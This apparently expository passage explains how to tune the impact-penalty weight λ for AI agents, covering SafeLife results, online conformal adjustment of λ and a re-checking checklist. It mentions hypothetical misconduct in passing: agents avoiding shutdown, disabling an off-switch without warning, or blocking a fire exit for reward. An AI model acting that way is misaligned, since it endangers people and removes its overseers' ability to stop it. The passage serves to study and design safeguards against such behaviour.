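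Even so, the lack of a scale did little harm. The researchers tuned their settings on one task and reused them on the other three, where the penalized agent's side effect scores were about 75%, 63% and 39% of an unpenalized agent's. Turner later wrote that SafeLife had shown normalization to be unnecessary, and that he would probably have removed it from the equations.

SafeLife supports this when designers can try several values of λ in the same kind of world, with the same discount factor. It didn't test what happens when an agent acquires new tools after tuning. Without a scale, a longer horizon can also make the penalty stricter. Permanently losing a goal worth 1 per step has a raw penalty of about 33 at SafeLife's γ of 0.97, and 250 at a γ of 0.996. For a task that gives a single reward of fixed size, the same λ would be 7.5 times as strict about permanent changes at the higher γ.

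### Adjusting λ from observed violations

A designer can also keep adjusting λ after deployment. Overman and Bayati do this instead of using a scale, though they note that it suits extremely rare catastrophes less well. Their update rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*. After each step, the new value is

λ + η(loss − target).

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the last step went, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. (The original paper reverses the sign, because a larger λ there means a bolder agent.)

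Suppose the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A violation raises λ by 0.095, and a step without one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps offset one violation, so λ holds steady when one step in 20 is a violation, which is the target rate.

The proof is short. Adding up all the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

average loss = target + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT).

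If λ can't rise forever, the last term shrinks toward zero as T grows. To show that it can't, Lekeufack and colleagues assume the system is *eventually safe*, meaning that there is a value of λ, here called λ_safe, at which the average loss over some fixed number of steps K is no higher than the target. Once λ has been above λ_safe for that long, the updates stop pushing it up. The average loss therefore exceeds the target by at most

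((λ_safe − starting λ)/η + K)/T.

The result doesn't depend on how situations arise, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

It gives another reason to start with a severe penalty. Suppose λ_safe is 2 and K is 1. The agent may exceed the target by up to 16 violations if λ starts at 0.5, but by only one if λ starts at 2.

In one of the paper's simulations, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt. Violations were frequent and easy to see, and they did little harm. The rule adjusted the belt's speed based on the share of failed grasps and kept failures within the 5% target over 1,000 runs, although the robot had no model of how speed affected failure.

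The other robot experiment used recorded paths of pedestrians. The rule adjusted how strongly a robot avoided people and was meant to keep it at least two meters from the nearest person on average. With a step size of 50, the robot adapted too slowly and collided with someone. With step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, it reached its goal without collisions and its average distance stayed above two meters, but in each run it still came within 1.3 meters of a person.

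Dropping the scale doesn't remove the units problem here, because η has to match the units of λ. If the auxiliary rewards were ten times smaller, λ_safe would be 20 instead of 2. With η still at 0.1 and λ still starting at 0.5, there could be up to 196 extra violations.

### What online adjustment can replace

The update can correct for units unknown in advance and for penalties that all change slowly together. Suppose the agent's auxiliary estimates shrink as it learns, so that λ_safe rises by 0.001 per step. With η at 0.1, λ rises with it, and the long-run violation rate exceeds the target by at most 0.001/0.1, or one percentage point.

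λ adapts slowly to a sudden change, because in this example it can rise by only 0.095 per step, and only after a violation. If a new tool raises λ_safe from 2 to 20, the agent has to commit at least 190 violations before λ reaches 20. A denominator that follows the agent's power changes immediately, without any violations, although the no-op scale changes in the wrong direction for this purpose.

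A single λ also can't be right for very different states. Suppose one agent runs both of the earlier warehouses. A routine reassignment earns 0.1 in task reward in either warehouse, but its raw penalty is 0.5 in the small one and 50 in the large one. In the small warehouse, the agent could also earn 0.05 by blocking a fire exit, for a raw penalty of 5.

Without a scale, λ has to be below 0.002 for work to continue in the large warehouse and above 0.01 to keep the fire exit clear in the small one. Online adjustment would move λ up and down without ever satisfying both conditions. Dividing by the no-op scale, which is 10 in one warehouse and 1,000 in the other, makes any λ between 0.1 and 2 satisfy both. (If the same fire exit were in the large warehouse, that scale would let the agent block it.)

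The long-run average can also hide a difference between the two warehouses. An agent that spends half its time in each meets a 5% target if it commits violations on 10% of steps in one and none in the other. A designer could use a separate λ for each warehouse, but would have to adjust each λ using only the violations in that warehouse.

Adjusting λ also cannot prevent a first irreversible failure. The rule raises λ only after a loss and keeps lowering it until then. In the running example, 200 steps without a loss lower λ by 1. The rule is in effect a search for the point at which violations begin, which is reckless when a violation could be a collapsed bridge rather than a dropped item. One collapse in 10,000 steps is an average loss of 0.0001, so the agent could destroy a bridge and still be far below its target loss.

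Setting the target to zero doesn't solve this. λ would then never fall, but it would still rise only after the first collapse. A better option is to count warning signs, such as driving too heavy a load onto the bridge, as losses. The pedestrian experiment similarly measured distance instead of collisions. This approach works only if smaller violations come before the disaster and someone can recognize them. An agent that disables its off-switch in a single action may give no warning.

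The designer can also use the buffer criterion to set a minimum for λ, which would be 0.1 in Turner's example. The minimum can only raise λ above the value the update would give it, so the limit on the long-run average still holds as long as the minimum is no higher than λ_safe.

### Re-checking λ after a change

A new model, a new tool or a longer horizon can change the penalties, and retraining the auxiliary network can change them even if the agent and its task stay the same. The change may not show until a violation occurs, so the designer should test the agent in simulation, or with its actions blocked, before it resumes work.

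1. Before the change, choose a fixed set of test actions and record the raw penalty and the scale for each. The set should include several pieces of ordinary work, a temporary side effect, a permanent one, and a gain in power such as avoiding shutdown. Record the task reward that each action brings as well.

2. After the change, measure the same actions again and calculate how much each penalty has shrunk. If there is no denominator, use the raw penalties.

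3. If all the penalties have shrunk by about the same factor k, multiply λ by k. For the robot that received new equipment, a λ of 0.67 would become about 3.5. Then check that the agent still finishes its work, since that value is far above the gridworlds' limit of 1.

4. If the penalties have shrunk by different factors, don't use an average. When the same robot's γ went from 0.9 to 0.996, for example, raising λ 25-fold would have restored the penalty for briefly removing the vase but made the penalty for breaking it 25 times as strict. The designer has to decide which kind of damage λ should prevent and find another safeguard for the rest, such as a longer comparison with inaction.

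5. Estimate the buffer again from the largest impact of any reasonable plan and the smallest impact of any catastrophic one. If the result is 1 or less, the criterion no longer guarantees that any λ is safe, and the agent shouldn't return to work on the strength of the penalty alone.

6. Otherwise, start again from a λ at which the agent does nothing and relax it in steps smaller than the buffer. Stop at the first value that makes the agent useful. If that value is far below the one predicted in step 3, ordinary work has probably become more disruptive than the test actions suggested, and the buffer may be smaller than the estimate.
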